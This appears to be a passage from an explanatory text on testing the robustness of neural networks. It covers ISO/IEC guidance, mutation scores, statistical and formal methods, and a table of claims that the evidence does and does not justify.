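Mutation scores, drops in accuracy and interactions from a crossed design all belong with the statistical methods. ISO/IEC includes different settings of the trained model, such as quantised weights, in this category, so post-training mutants fit there alongside altered inputs. Some steps of the combined test are empirical, such as asking people whether an altered image still shows the same object. No part of the test is formal unless the tester adds a proof, and ISO/IEC warns that testing is unlikely to cover enough variation to guarantee performance.

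The 2021 document is a technical report that gives background, so a company cannot cite it as certifying a network. ISO/IEC published a second part, on using formal methods, in 2023, and has been developing a third on statistical methods. Wang and colleagues' survey cites a draft of the second part that defines a network's domain as the set of its possible inputs, described by features of the environment. Any claim of robustness should state that domain. ISO/IEC gives "robust to inputs unlike the training data" as an example of a goal that is too vague, because whether a network meets it could depend on which inputs the tester chose.

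### Sentences that the evidence supports

PRoA certified 57.8% of images as failing less than 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly write that this share of images will produce errors more than 5% of the time.

A justified sentence names the object tested, the changes, how the tester chose them and what happened. Here are examples from hypothetical evaluations:

| Evidence | Justified | Not justified |
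|---|---|---|
| One failure | "The network misread image 47 when we rotated it by 6°." | "The network cannot handle rotation." |
| A finite list without failures | "The network classified these 100 images correctly under each of the 30 listed alterations." | "The network is robust to blur, noise and rotation." |
| Random trials | "We drew 3,000 images at random from the hospital's 2026 scans and rotated each once by a random angle within 5°. There were no errors, so with 95% confidence the failure rate for such scans and rotations is below about 0.1%." | "The network is 99.9% safe." |
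| A mutation score | "The test set killed 92% of the mutants that these operators produced at these strengths." | "The test set detects 92% of faults." |
| A crossed design | "In 3,000 trials, each with a new random image, weight-noise mutant and blur, there were no errors. With 95% confidence, the failure rate for such combinations is below about 0.1%." | "The network is certified against hardware faults in poor weather." |
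| A formal proof | "For 18 of 100 images, no rotation within 5° changes the network's correct answer, assuming the stated method of interpolation." | "The network fails on the other 82 images." |
| A smoothing certificate | "With 99.9% confidence, no rotation within 30° changes the majority vote for this image." | "No rotation within 30° changes the network's answer." |
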